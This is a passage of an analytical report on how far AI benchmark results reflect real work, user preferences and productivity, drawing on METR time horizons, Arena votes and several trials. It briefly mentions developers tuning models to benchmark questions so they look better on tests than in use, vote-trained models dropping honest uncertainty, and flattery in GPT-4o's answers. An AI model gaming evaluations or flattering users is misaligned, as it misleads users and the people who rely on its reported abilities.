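Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, its strongest model, but the chart covers a single period, so it doesn't show a trend. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares data from Google and OpenAI with forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

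Naam estimates benchmark time horizons with a rule of thumb that links METR's horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Projecting from newer models' scores, Naam gets 80% horizons of almost nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's records, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long as the one in Google's. By his figures, the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

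Naam also argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. If he is right, benchmarks overstate how fast agents are becoming useful, as well as how useful they already are. A few more doublings, which would make up for a gap of a fixed factor, may therefore not be enough.

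In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin does not accuse METR or the forecasters of dishonesty. METR has long acknowledged many of the differences between its tasks and real ones, and he quotes its list. METR's tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people or agents, resources such as computing time are rarely scarce, and a single mistake rarely ruins everything. Lee adds that at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Launching a large training run involves several of these difficulties, since it uses scarce computers and a bad setting can waste all the time spent on them. That may be one reason OpenAI's agents do so much worse at launching runs than at monitoring them.

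### How much of the gap is measurement?

Naam's factor of 33 compares a projected horizon with a recorded one. The last point on the METR chart he shows is Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of four hours, which is 15 times as long as 16 minutes. Using this measured horizon instead of one inferred from other benchmarks therefore reduces the factor from 33 to 15. Newer models may well have longer horizons, but nobody has shown that five more points on the index still double the horizon at that level.

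The two sides also measure human time differently. METR times capable people who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the field and the code can be up to ten times faster. If a nine-hour METR task would take an OpenAI researcher under an hour, OpenAI's gap shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold. The same adjustment shrinks Google's from 41-fold to about fourfold. Naam correctly stresses that the original gaps are larger than tenfold, but the remaining factor of three or four is small enough for other differences in measurement to explain.

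The full tenfold correction may not apply, though. OpenAI groups its tasks by the estimated time "a human would take", which could mean a researcher on the team or an outsider. Estimates for the two could differ a lot, and the classifier may have mixed them. With a threefold correction, OpenAI's gap would still be elevenfold.

Vague and impossible requests shorten an agent's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, more than its 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests fail whatever the agent does, because the researcher asked for something impossible or a tool was broken. To reach 80% overall, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest. On METR's curve with a slope *β* of 1, these failures cut the 80% horizon by 75% and the 50% horizon by 30%. If 20% of requests were certain to fail, the agent would have no 80% horizon, even if it completed every other task.

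Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But the size of the correction strongly affects the result. In the example, reducing the share of hopeless requests from 15% to 10% doubles the 80% horizon. He describes adjusting only OpenAI's figure, which may also explain some of the difference between its 16 minutes and Google's nine.

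Some failures on vague requests should count against the agent. Real employees get unclear instructions too, and a good one asks a question or works out what the manager meant. An agent that spends an hour on the wrong task has failed in a way that matters to the user, even if a clearer request would have prevented the mistake. But no employee could complete an impossible request, so counting one against the agent doesn't help us judge what a better model could do.

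The records may also cover different models from the forecasts. Forecasters usually start from the strongest model's scores, while employees use whichever model is convenient. OpenAI says many of its staff use GPT-6.2 Sol, its cheaper model, by default. Google's figure comes from different models and tasks, so we can't use the difference between nine and 16 minutes to rank the two companies' models.

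### Slow growth at 80%, fast growth on long tasks

Naam's claim that progress in real work is slow seems to conflict with OpenAI's figures for longer tasks, which rose quickly. Much of the conflict comes from using 80% as the standard.

METR's curve is defined by two numbers, the 50% horizon and the slope *β*, and OpenAI's figures for the two groups of tasks are just enough to calculate both. The table places the groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. The upper rows use a separate slope for March and for October, while the lower rows use the average of the two slopes for both months.

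| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 min | 2.2 h | 2.6× |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3× |
| 50% horizon, same slope | 37 min | 2.5 h | 4.1× |
| 80% horizon, same slope | 7 min | 28 min | 4.1× |

The 80% horizon barely moves in seven months if the slopes are separate, as Naam found. The match with his 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted the data first. The horizon doubles every three and a half months if the slopes are the same, about as fast as METR's recent trend. The two assumptions give almost the same four success rates and differ only when we extend the curves to tasks of a few minutes.

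Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis supports a single slope for METR's data, but a single slope may not fit OpenAI's. METR's tasks have clear instructions, whereas hopeless requests at OpenAI would keep the success rate on short tasks down even as agents got much better at long ones. The slope really would flatten then, and the 80% horizon would grow slowly. Success rates on OpenAI's shorter tasks are better evidence on this question than any extrapolation, and Naam's month-by-month comparison is a reason to take slow growth at 80% seriously.

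Even so, the success rate on half-day tasks rose from 13% to 35%, which an 80% horizon can't reflect. By the break-even rule, a researcher who can check results quickly may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds a third of the time, but someone who wants to stop checking needs a success rate much higher than 80% and has gained little since March.

### Where the models themselves fall short

Differences in measurement can't explain why the same company's agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. Task length might explain some of the gap, since a person watching a training run mostly waits, and an agent could do the same job in a few short checks. But writing code is one of the things these models have practised most, and they score very well on coding benchmarks, so they seem to be weak specifically at working on a large system that many other programs depend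 on.

The same goes for judgement and missing context. Models did worse on GDPval's tasks when the researchers removed background information and changed nothing else, and METR's staff found none of the models' proposed evaluations useful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that some parts of AI research are being automated but people remain involved.

Developers can also make a model look better on tests than it is in use by tuning it to the kinds of questions found in benchmarks. Some Google employees suspect such a gap in Gemini 4 Argon, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which relays a Bloomberg report. They say it programs unevenly and has problems building websites and apps, while others at the company think it has caught up with its rivals. These complaints are weak evidence, since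 they are anonymous and every large company has some, but they concern the same kind of work in which Google's own records show an 80% horizon of only nine minutes.

Agents are considerably worse at real work than their benchmark horizons suggest, but probably not 33 times worse. Most of that factor could come from extrapolation and from comparing insiders' hours with outsiders', and the part due to the models themselves is concentrated in certain kinds of work. A team at OpenAI deciding what to delegate would learn more from the separate rates for monitoring and serving code than from either overall horizon, 16 minutes or nine hours.

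## Can users tell a better model from a worse one?

OpenAI and Google record how often their agents succeed, but most people choose a model by impression. A manager who has a model summarize her contracts might notice that the summaries have changed since last month (detection), like one model's summaries more than another's (preference), or be content with what she gets (satisfaction). She can do all three without judging correctness, such as whether a summary leaves out the renewal clause. She would probably not notice if an update halved the number of missing clauses without changing the style, and she might be pleased with an update that doubled them but made the summaries friendlier.

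### How votes become ratings

Most of the evidence on preference comes from blind comparisons, in which people judge answers without knowing which model wrote them. The website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has collected millions of these comparisons. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models side by side, then picks the better answer, calls a tie or says both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

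The votes feed a rating scale like the one used in chess. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, give the formula that turns a rating gap into a win rate. A model rated *Δ* points above its opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*Δ*/400))

where a win counts as one and a tie as half. A 70-point lead gives an expected score of 60%. Leaving ties aside, voters would pick the higher-rated model six times out of ten and the other one four times.

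A few conversations aren't enough for a user to notice that one model beats another 60% of the time. To distinguish that win rate from a coin flip by the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a real difference), she would need to run about 200 blind comparisons. Halving the lead, to a 55% win rate, roughly quadruples that number.

The table applies the formula to the everyday-chat ratings that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points.

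| Rating gap | Example | Expected score of the higher-rated model | Comparisons one person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | First and second place | 51% | about 19,000 |
| 34 points | First and fifteenth place | 55% | about 800 |
| 70 points | None, for illustration | 60% | about 200 |
| 91 points | First place and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63% | about 120 |

Arena says DeepSeek-V4-Flash costs a hundredth as much as the leading models, yet it would still score 37% against the best of them. So for everyday chat, most people could switch to a far cheaper model and be disappointed only slightly more often.

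The order at the top of Arena's ranking means little. The table gives no margins of error, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jenny Huang and others which found that removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first. Larger gaps are much more informative because Arena has over nine million votes. A large group of users can have a real preference for one model even if no single user could detect it.

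### Length, formatting and tone

A voter may prefer an answer for its content or its presentation. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft by a University of Toronto economist, uses Arena votes and conversations from 2024 and 2025 to separate the two. It applies the method economists use to estimate how much car buyers value fuel economy or engine size. The method treats each answer as a bundle of features, such as its tone, its formatting and the benchmark scores of the model that wrote it, and estimates how much each adds to the chance of winning a vote.

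Voters liked answers from models with high benchmark scores. They also liked a positive tone and strongly disliked negative or tentative answers. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance. The best length depends on the request. For example, someone planning a trip to Paris may want a long answer with headings, but someone who asks for a concise Python script doesn't. Voters liked complex language in mathematics and coding but mostly disliked it in practical guidance.

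Users' dislike of tentative answers makes their votes a less reliable measure of quality. A developer who trains a model to win votes has a reason to remove "I'm not sure" from its answers, even when it is honest.

Caoui then estimated why the models available in July 2025 were worth more to users than those of July 2024. Greater intelligence, measured by benchmark scores, reasoning ability and the amount of text a model can take in, accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user. The rest came from style, which includes tone, readability and formatting. Intelligence accounted for 71% of the gain in coding, while style accounted for 44–47% in practical guidance. These shares depend on the benchmarks capturing all of a model's intelligence. If they miss some of it, and the smarter models also write better, the method attributes some of the gain from intelligence to style.

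### GPT-4o and GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT. Within hours, users complained that the new model's style was cold and robotic, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back about a day after retiring it. Yet GPT-5 was far more capable on benchmarks reported by the technology news site VentureBeat. It scored 75% on a set of real coding problems, against 31% for GPT-4o, and 95% on a mathematics competition, against 71%.

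The complaints came from people who knew which model they were using and had just lost one they liked, so blind comparisons were the obvious check. Surge AI had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations with the two models at once, under random labels. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest a tie. Surge describes this as a clear preference for GPT-4o, but it is within the range of chance. If the two models were equally popular, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight. (Surge sells human evaluations to AI developers and so has an interest in showing that benchmarks miss something, although it paid for this study itself.)

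The evaluators had only personal conversations with the models, such as seeking sensitive life advice, venting and chatting casually. Surge deliberately left out science and advanced reasoning, where GPT-5's advantage was largest, and tested the version of GPT-5 made for chat. The result is therefore weak evidence of which model was more useful overall, but it does show that a model can have a large lead on benchmarks and no visible advantage in personal conversations.

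The evaluators distinguished the models more sharply on particular qualities. They found problems with flattery in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. One evaluator, who had asked about a lack of success in dating, thought GPT-5 was much better because GPT-4o only offered reassurance. Others found GPT-4o warmer and more perceptive. The evaluators thought both models sounded robotic more than half the time, GPT-5 more often than GPT-4o.

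An informal voting site had a slightly different result. An anonymous developer built it to let people choose between answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 over 5, 10 or 20 rounds, and VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. This is very weak evidence, because people chose whether to post, and someone with no preference would still pick one model or the other at least 13 times out of 20 in about a quarter of attempts. The developer also told both models to give short answers without formatting, which removed part of what people liked or disliked about them.

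Arena's current ratings are closer to Surge's result. They rank the March 2025 version of GPT-4o 101st, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort 113th, and the chat version of GPT-5 126th. A gap of a dozen places can mean a difference of only a few points, and people voted on the models partly at different times. But Arena's visitors ask about anything they like, so GPT-5's weak showing isn't limited to emotional conversations.

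### Noticing a change of model

The voting site's developer removed the formatting because it made the models too easy to tell apart. People can evidently detect a new model by its style, but detecting one by its accuracy is much harder, as an experiment with an older technology found.

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in photographs from the American Civil War. For each photograph, a face-recognition program returned a ranked list of similar faces, and the participant looked for the same person among them. Each time, the program used one of two Microsoft models at random, one from 2017 and one from 2021. In a benchmark on the same photographs, the newer model found 76% of the correct matches and the older one 54%. The newer model returned about 20 faces on average, compared with 378 for the older one.

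After each search, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous one. They were right 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the model had changed, 57% said so, but 62% also said so when it hadn't. They couldn't tell even though the screen showed the number of results from both searches. Since the photograph usually changed too, they may have thought that some faces had more lookalikes.

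Yet participants did notice some difference in quality. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the newer model's accuracy at 34 on average and the older one's at 18. The two findings are compatible because ratings varied greatly from one search to the next. Mohanty and colleagues' statistics imply that a random search with the newer model would be rated higher than a random search with the older one only about 58% of the time, roughly the win rate expected from a 55-point gap on Arena. A difference of that size is easy to detect with a thousand ratings of each model, but one user can't detect it by comparing today's result with yesterday's.

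This experiment also had right answers, so it was possible to measure how well people judged correctness. Participants recognized 63% of the correct matches on their screen with the newer model and 56% with the older one. They were no better at rejecting wrong matches. When a list contained no correct match, they accepted 28% of the faces they examined from the newer model and 25% from the older one, which was not a significant difference. A more accurate model's mistakes also look more plausible, since even its wrong faces resemble the person in the photograph.

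A user can benefit from a better model without being able to tell that it is better. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the better model barely improved people's performance, but that seems too pessimistic because their recognition figures count only the matches shown on screen. If we multiply those figures by the share of correct matches each model found, people would end up with about 48% of all correct matches using the newer model and 30% using the older one. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages from two different tests.

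It is uncertain how far this carries over to chatbots. A conversation has many more cues than a list of faces, and regular users know a model's habits. But the contract summary has the same problem as the photographs because each contract is different, so a worse summary could come from a worse model or a harder contract.

### Satisfied with different products

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports 388 responses to a survey of AI assistant users in late 2025. On a five-point scale, users gave Claude an average satisfaction rating of 3.80, ChatGPT and DeepSeek 3.78 each, Gemini 3.51 and Llama 2.95. Paying ChatGPT users rated it 3.87, not significantly higher than the 3.72 from free users.

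The survey is too small to show that the leading assistants are equally good or that paying is pointless. Only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek, so Claude could be a third of a point ahead of ChatGPT or a third of a point behind it. For ChatGPT, with 69 paying and 69 free users, paying users could be anywhere from half a point more satisfied than free users to slightly less satisfied. The five-point scale also leaves little room to distinguish between products that people mostly like.

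Self-selection is a bigger problem, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it. Each assistant's score comes from people who had used it in the past six months. Suppose one assistant suits 80% of the people who try it and another suits 40%, and that nine out of ten people stop using an assistant that doesn't suit them. Among those who stay, 98% are satisfied with the first assistant and 87% with the second, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 11. Awan and colleagues see signs of this in their data, since people who had used ChatGPT longer tended to be more satisfied with it.

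People also choose whether to pay, and those who do may bring harder work and higher expectations. They may therefore be no happier with a better answer to a hard question than free users are with a decent answer to an easy one. To find out what the paid version adds, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the free users and compare the two groups.

The respondents were far from typical. Awan and colleagues recruited them mostly through AI and technology forums on Reddit and through professional networks. About 80% used AI daily and 82% used at least two assistants, so they were more likely than most people to know the alternatives. If they barely distinguish between the leading assistants, casual users probably distinguish between them even less, though this is a guess.

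Ratings differed much more by which assistant a person had used first than by which of the leading assistants they were rating. People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while people who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. The second group may have compared ChatGPT with what they were used to, or they may have tried it because they are hard to please.

### Rising standards

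If people compare each answer with what they have come to expect, a model that never changes should seem to get worse as its competitors improve. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes between fixed versions of models, for which the developer had either published the weights or sold a dated version that it promised not to update. For each pair of models, they tracked how often voters said both answers were bad.

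Within the same pair, that share rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base of about 17%. It rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Over the whole period, the month-by-month estimates rise by nearly 18 points, or about 1.2 a month. The 1.71-point average is probably higher because 92% of the votes date from 2024, when the share rose faster.

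The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed level. Among voters who picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share held steady, with an estimated trend of 0.00 points a month and a total change over seven months of at most about two points in either direction. So people became harder to please but no worse at telling the models apart. In 2023, however, the stronger model's share fell by as much as nine points in the first months, when there were few votes, and only partly recovered.

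Meanwhile the models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would have scored 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so a satisfaction survey over those 15 months might have shown no progress. Subtracting the 18-point rise from the final rate suggests that people with the standards of May 2023 would have rejected both answers in only about 3% of the August 2024 comparisons, though this estimate is uncertain by about five points either way.

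Chen and colleagues also checked whether harder questions, quiet changes in how companies ran the models, or the site's design could explain the rise in rejections. The rise was still 1.57 points a month after adjusting for language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 among easy English questions. It was faster, at 2.12 points, for pairs of models with published weights, which cannot change. It also continued between redesigns of the site. Leaving out the last week, when traffic surged and rejections jumped, lowers the rate to 1.56.

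Individual voters became harsher over time, and harsher people also joined. Among 24,508 voters who took part over at least a month, the same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month. When voters judged the same pair again at least a month later, the figure was 2.30, though with a wide margin of error. New voters were harsher by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next, so standards seem to rise gradually.

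The data identify voters by network address, which seriously weakens the tests within a single voter. One address can cover a household or university, and an internet provider can reassign it to a stranger. A voter who seems to have become harsher may therefore be a fussier person using the same address. If newcomers were just replacing old voters, we would expect the rise at recurring addresses to match the rise among first-time voters, about 1.25 points a month. It was faster, but this is only modest evidence that individuals changed, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

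Harder questions could also explain the apparent rise in standards. The records label questions for traits such as complexity and specialist knowledge but don't include their text, and people who return to a site for comparing AI models may learn which questions the models get wrong. For questions that many visitors asked in the same form, the estimated rise was 1.61 points, but there were too few votes to rule out zero. Even if standards did rise, we can't tell from the votes whether people wanted better answers or had learned to spot more flaws. These voters also chose to compare chatbots, so they may not be typical users. The data end in August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and standards may have risen faster or levelled off since then.

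Complaints that a model "got dumber" are therefore poor evidence that it did, though they are sometimes right. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in June 2023 than it had in March. Developers can tell a real decline from an apparent one by keeping old, unchanged models in their tests. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 appeared to be getting worse. When Chen and colleagues adjusted each model's trend by subtracting the trend among pairs that didn't include that model, the average decline shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

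### Do harder questions separate the models?

A common explanation for the small gaps is that everyday questions have become too easy. If both models can suggest a good dinner recipe, only long or expert tasks will show which is better.

Arena's ratings by subject don't support the simplest version of this idea. Arena rates the top two models one point apart on software and IT questions, four points apart on creative writing, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads, and seven points apart on chat in general. But the top two are only one pair, and they could happen to be equally good at software. Software questions can also be easy, and voters who don't run the code may be judging the explanation around it.

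Comparing the same models on different tests is more informative. In everyday chat, Arena voters like Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1, from September, about equally, with ratings of 1,503 and 1,502. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Models* uses to rank models, Fable 5.1 scores 164. Opus 4.6 is at least six points behind, since it is not in the top ten, which ends at 158. By Naam's rule of thumb, a gap of that size means Fable 5.1 can complete tasks more than twice as long at the same success rate. OpenAI's release of 3 September leads Epoch's index, yet no OpenAI model is among Arena's top 15.

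So the models differ on harder tests, but chat votes barely reflect the difference. These figures don't separate the effect of easy questions from the effect of style. People might like how Opus 4.6 writes, which would make up for weaker answers.

People who use the models for technical work distinguish between them a little more in their ratings. In Awan and colleagues' survey, Claude scored 4.00 for technical and analytical tasks and Gemini scored 3.19. This difference was significant and much wider than the one in overall satisfaction. Claude's lead over ChatGPT, which scored 3.65, could be due to chance. Caoui similarly finds that intelligence matters more to voters in coding than in practical guidance.

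The explanation seems about half right. Long tasks do show differences between models, but an expert subject isn't enough to show them if the person judging has only a minute and no way to check the answer. Even GDPval's expert graders, who took far longer, often disagreed. The manager choosing between two models would learn more by running both on old contracts whose terms she already knows, and counting the missing clauses, than by deciding which summary she prefers. If one model gets 90% of summaries right and the other 70%, she would need about 60 contracts to be reasonably sure of seeing the difference.

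## Do better models make their users more productive?

The manager can tell which model writes better summaries by counting missing clauses, but that count doesn't measure how much time the better model would save her. Suppose a summary takes her 60 minutes by hand, 40 with last year's model and 35 with this year's. Last year's model saves her 20 minutes, and this year's saves another five. Most trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they can't show whether upgrading helps. To measure the extra five minutes, researchers would have to give similar people different models.

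### Translators with 13 different models

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments of this kind. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), he recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 language models, chosen at random. Each text took about ten minutes, and three experienced translators graded each translation out of seven. The models differed in *training compute*, the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

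Translators who used any of the models took 31% less time than those without one. Among those who had a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute was associated with a 12.3% reduction in time and a grade about a quarter of a point higher. Better models seem to have made these translators faster and more accurate. The results are probably less certain statistically than reported, because the analysis appears to treat each translator's five texts as independent. The models trained with more compute were probably also newer and better trained in other ways, so compute alone may not explain the 12.3% reduction.

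Extending this result to current models is risky. The 13 models spanned just over two tenfold increases in compute. Merali's economic forecast goes five tenfold increases beyond the largest of them, and it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. His main estimate is a straight line that removes 51 seconds per tenfold increase. Five more increases would cut the remaining time by 64%, and about three after that would cut it to zero. He also fits a curve that removes about 9% of the time with each increase, in which case five more would cut it by only 38%.

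Training compute has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do, because much progress now comes from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Users could gain more than either curve predicts, or less if most of their remaining time goes into reading the text and checking the translation.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a second paper with the same main title, tested over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models and a control group. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included evaluating vendor contracts, analysing the results of an experiment and making slides. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of at least five out of seven.

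| | With any model, compared with none | With ten times the training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: time | 31% less | 12% less |
| Translation: grade out of 7 | 0.2 higher (could be chance) | 0.25 higher |
| Professional tasks: time | 6% less (could be chance) | 6% less (could be chance) |
| Professional tasks: grade out of 7 | 0.6 higher | no change |

Merali's headline figure for having AI, an 81% rise in base earnings per minute, is much larger but comes from the same data. Averaging each worker's earnings per minute gives a lot of weight to people who finish very quickly. If one worker earns $15 in 5 minutes and another earns $15 in 45, their rates are $3 and $0.33 a minute, which average $1.67, although together they made $30 in 50 minutes, or $0.60 a minute. The 81% also depends on a statistical adjustment. Against the control group's actual average, the rise is 50%. The 6%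 is more useful to a firm that wants to know how many reports its staff can write in a week.

He also reports that each year of model progress reduced the time per task by 8%. This calculation includes the people who worked without AI, to whom he assigns the date November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It therefore mixes the effect of having AI with the effect of having better AI. If workers took 25 minutes alone and 20 minutes with any model, old or new, a line through all the data would still slope downwards, as if newer models saved more time.

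The comparison by training compute avoids this problem because it covers only people who had a model. Among them, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the margin of error runs from 16% less to 6% more. The experiment is too small to show whether better models made these professionals faster.

Merali separates analytical tasks from "agentic" ones, which involve several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Access to AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and $0.34 on agentic ones. The participants had only a text chatbot with very limited access to tools, so the gap is weak evidence about today's agents. He also finds that a year of model progress cut the time spent on analytical tasks by 10.7% and on agentic ones by 4.8%, but both figures are about 10% after he adjusts for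 participants' backgrounds.

On the analytical tasks, people working with AI averaged about 4.3 out of seven for quality whichever model they had, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. Graders also marked answers that the models had written on their own. These improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than six. Users of the strongest models would therefore have received better grades, on average, if they had submitted the model's answer unchanged.

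Merali concludes that people can improve work that is only slightly better than their own, but make much better work worse, bringing it closer to their own level. Participants may also have failed to recognise a good answer, or asked the model for help with only part of the task. Translators did get better grades with better models, perhaps because they could compare each sentence with the original. A consulting report is harder to judge, and a professional who can't tell that the model's draft is better than her own has no reason to leave it unchanged.

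### How users change their prompts

How much users gain from a better model can also depend on what they ask it to do. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, using two versions of OpenAI's image generator. In December 2023, they gave 1,893 people a target image and asked them to reproduce it by writing at least ten prompts. Each person used either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which. A program scored how closely each generated image matched the target.

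People using DALL-E 3 matched the target image more closely than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.19 standard deviations. At that difference, a random DALL-E 3 image would be closer to the target than a random DALL-E 2 image about 55% of the time. The DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer and reused more of their earlier wording. They didn't know which model they had, but they had seen from its images that it could follow detailed instructions.

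To separate the model's contribution from that of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts again on both models:

- Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3. The prompts were the same, so this gain came from the model.
- On DALL-E 3, the prompts that its own users had written scored another 0.0079 higher. The model was the same, so this gain came from the prompts.
- On DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 were no better than the ones written for DALL-E 2, within the margin of error.

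About half of the improvement therefore came from users changing their prompts, and the new prompts helped only with a model that could follow them. That share is uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from under a tenth to about nine-tenths. The experiment measured how closely the images matched their targets, not how much time users saved.

A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 secretly rewrote their prompts, as OpenAI's software did by default. The rewriting removed 58% of the gain over DALL-E 2, because GPT-4 often added details the user hadn't asked for or changed the prompt's meaning. It might have helped someone who wanted an attractive picture with no particular one in mind.

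If half the benefit of a new model depends on new prompts, people with fixed habits could miss much of it. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno studied how such habits form in about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 2023 and 2024. They separated what people asked for from how they phrased it, such as "can you" or a bare command. People kept making new kinds of requests but settled within about five sessions on two to four ways of phrasing them. These differed from person to person, so people were not all converging on whatever worked best.

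These habits weakened when people changed models. Among 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, phrasing differed more between their last GPT-3.5 sessions and their first GPT-4 sessions than it did among those last GPT-3.5 sessions. Some of this could be ordinary drift, since the GPT-4 sessions came later, and people may have tried the new model because they had a new kind of task. Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether the new phrasing led to better answers. Still, the change suggests that people experiment again when they know they have a new model. They may have less reason to if their chatbot switches models without their knowledge.

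### METR's trials with software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the best-known trial in which AI made people slower. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2–39%) but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Fortune notes that earlier research had used self-reported data or narrow, self-contained tasks, and quotes the economist Anders Humlum as saying that many real-world tasks "are not as easy as just typing into ChatGPT". The developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with models such as Claude 3.5, according to the newsletter Platformer, so the result applies to tools that are now far out of date.

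METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Some online posts announced an 18% productivity boost, but Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects that METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result.

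The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Withholding even a few tasks from a trial can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to an hour each, so it saves 18 of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial will show no saving.

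Developers also left some of the no-AI tasks unfinished, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long the original task had taken. Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up is probably larger than they measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of between 5% and 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. Its 20% estimate uses assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect, and isn't presented as a best guess.

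The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is also poor evidence that better models make developers more productive. The returning developers had newer models, but they also had agents instead of older coding assistants, more practice with AI and different tasks.

A more recent pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), isolated the effect of the model by randomly giving participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model, run faster. This design largely avoids the earlier problem because nobody has to give up AI. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

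That is a far larger gain than Merali found for a tenfold increase in compute, even though the two models came out only months apart. It also contrasts with Arena's ratings, in which chat users like Opus 4.6 about as much as Fable 5.1. But METR published the pilot as an unpolished research note, and the task suits AI unusually well because an agent can time the program after every change and immediately see whether it helped. Comparing the time needed to reach the same result can also make a small difference look large. If the last few hours of work with Opus 4.6 barely sped up the program, a slightly better result with Fable 5 would count as hours saved.

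### Why reported time savings are weak evidence

Asking people how much time AI saves them is much cheaper than running a trial, but they have to guess how long the task would have taken without AI. METR's first group of developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and their estimate was off by almost 40 percentage points. One plausible reason is that waiting for an agent and correcting its work feels easier than writing code, and people mistake less effort for less time.

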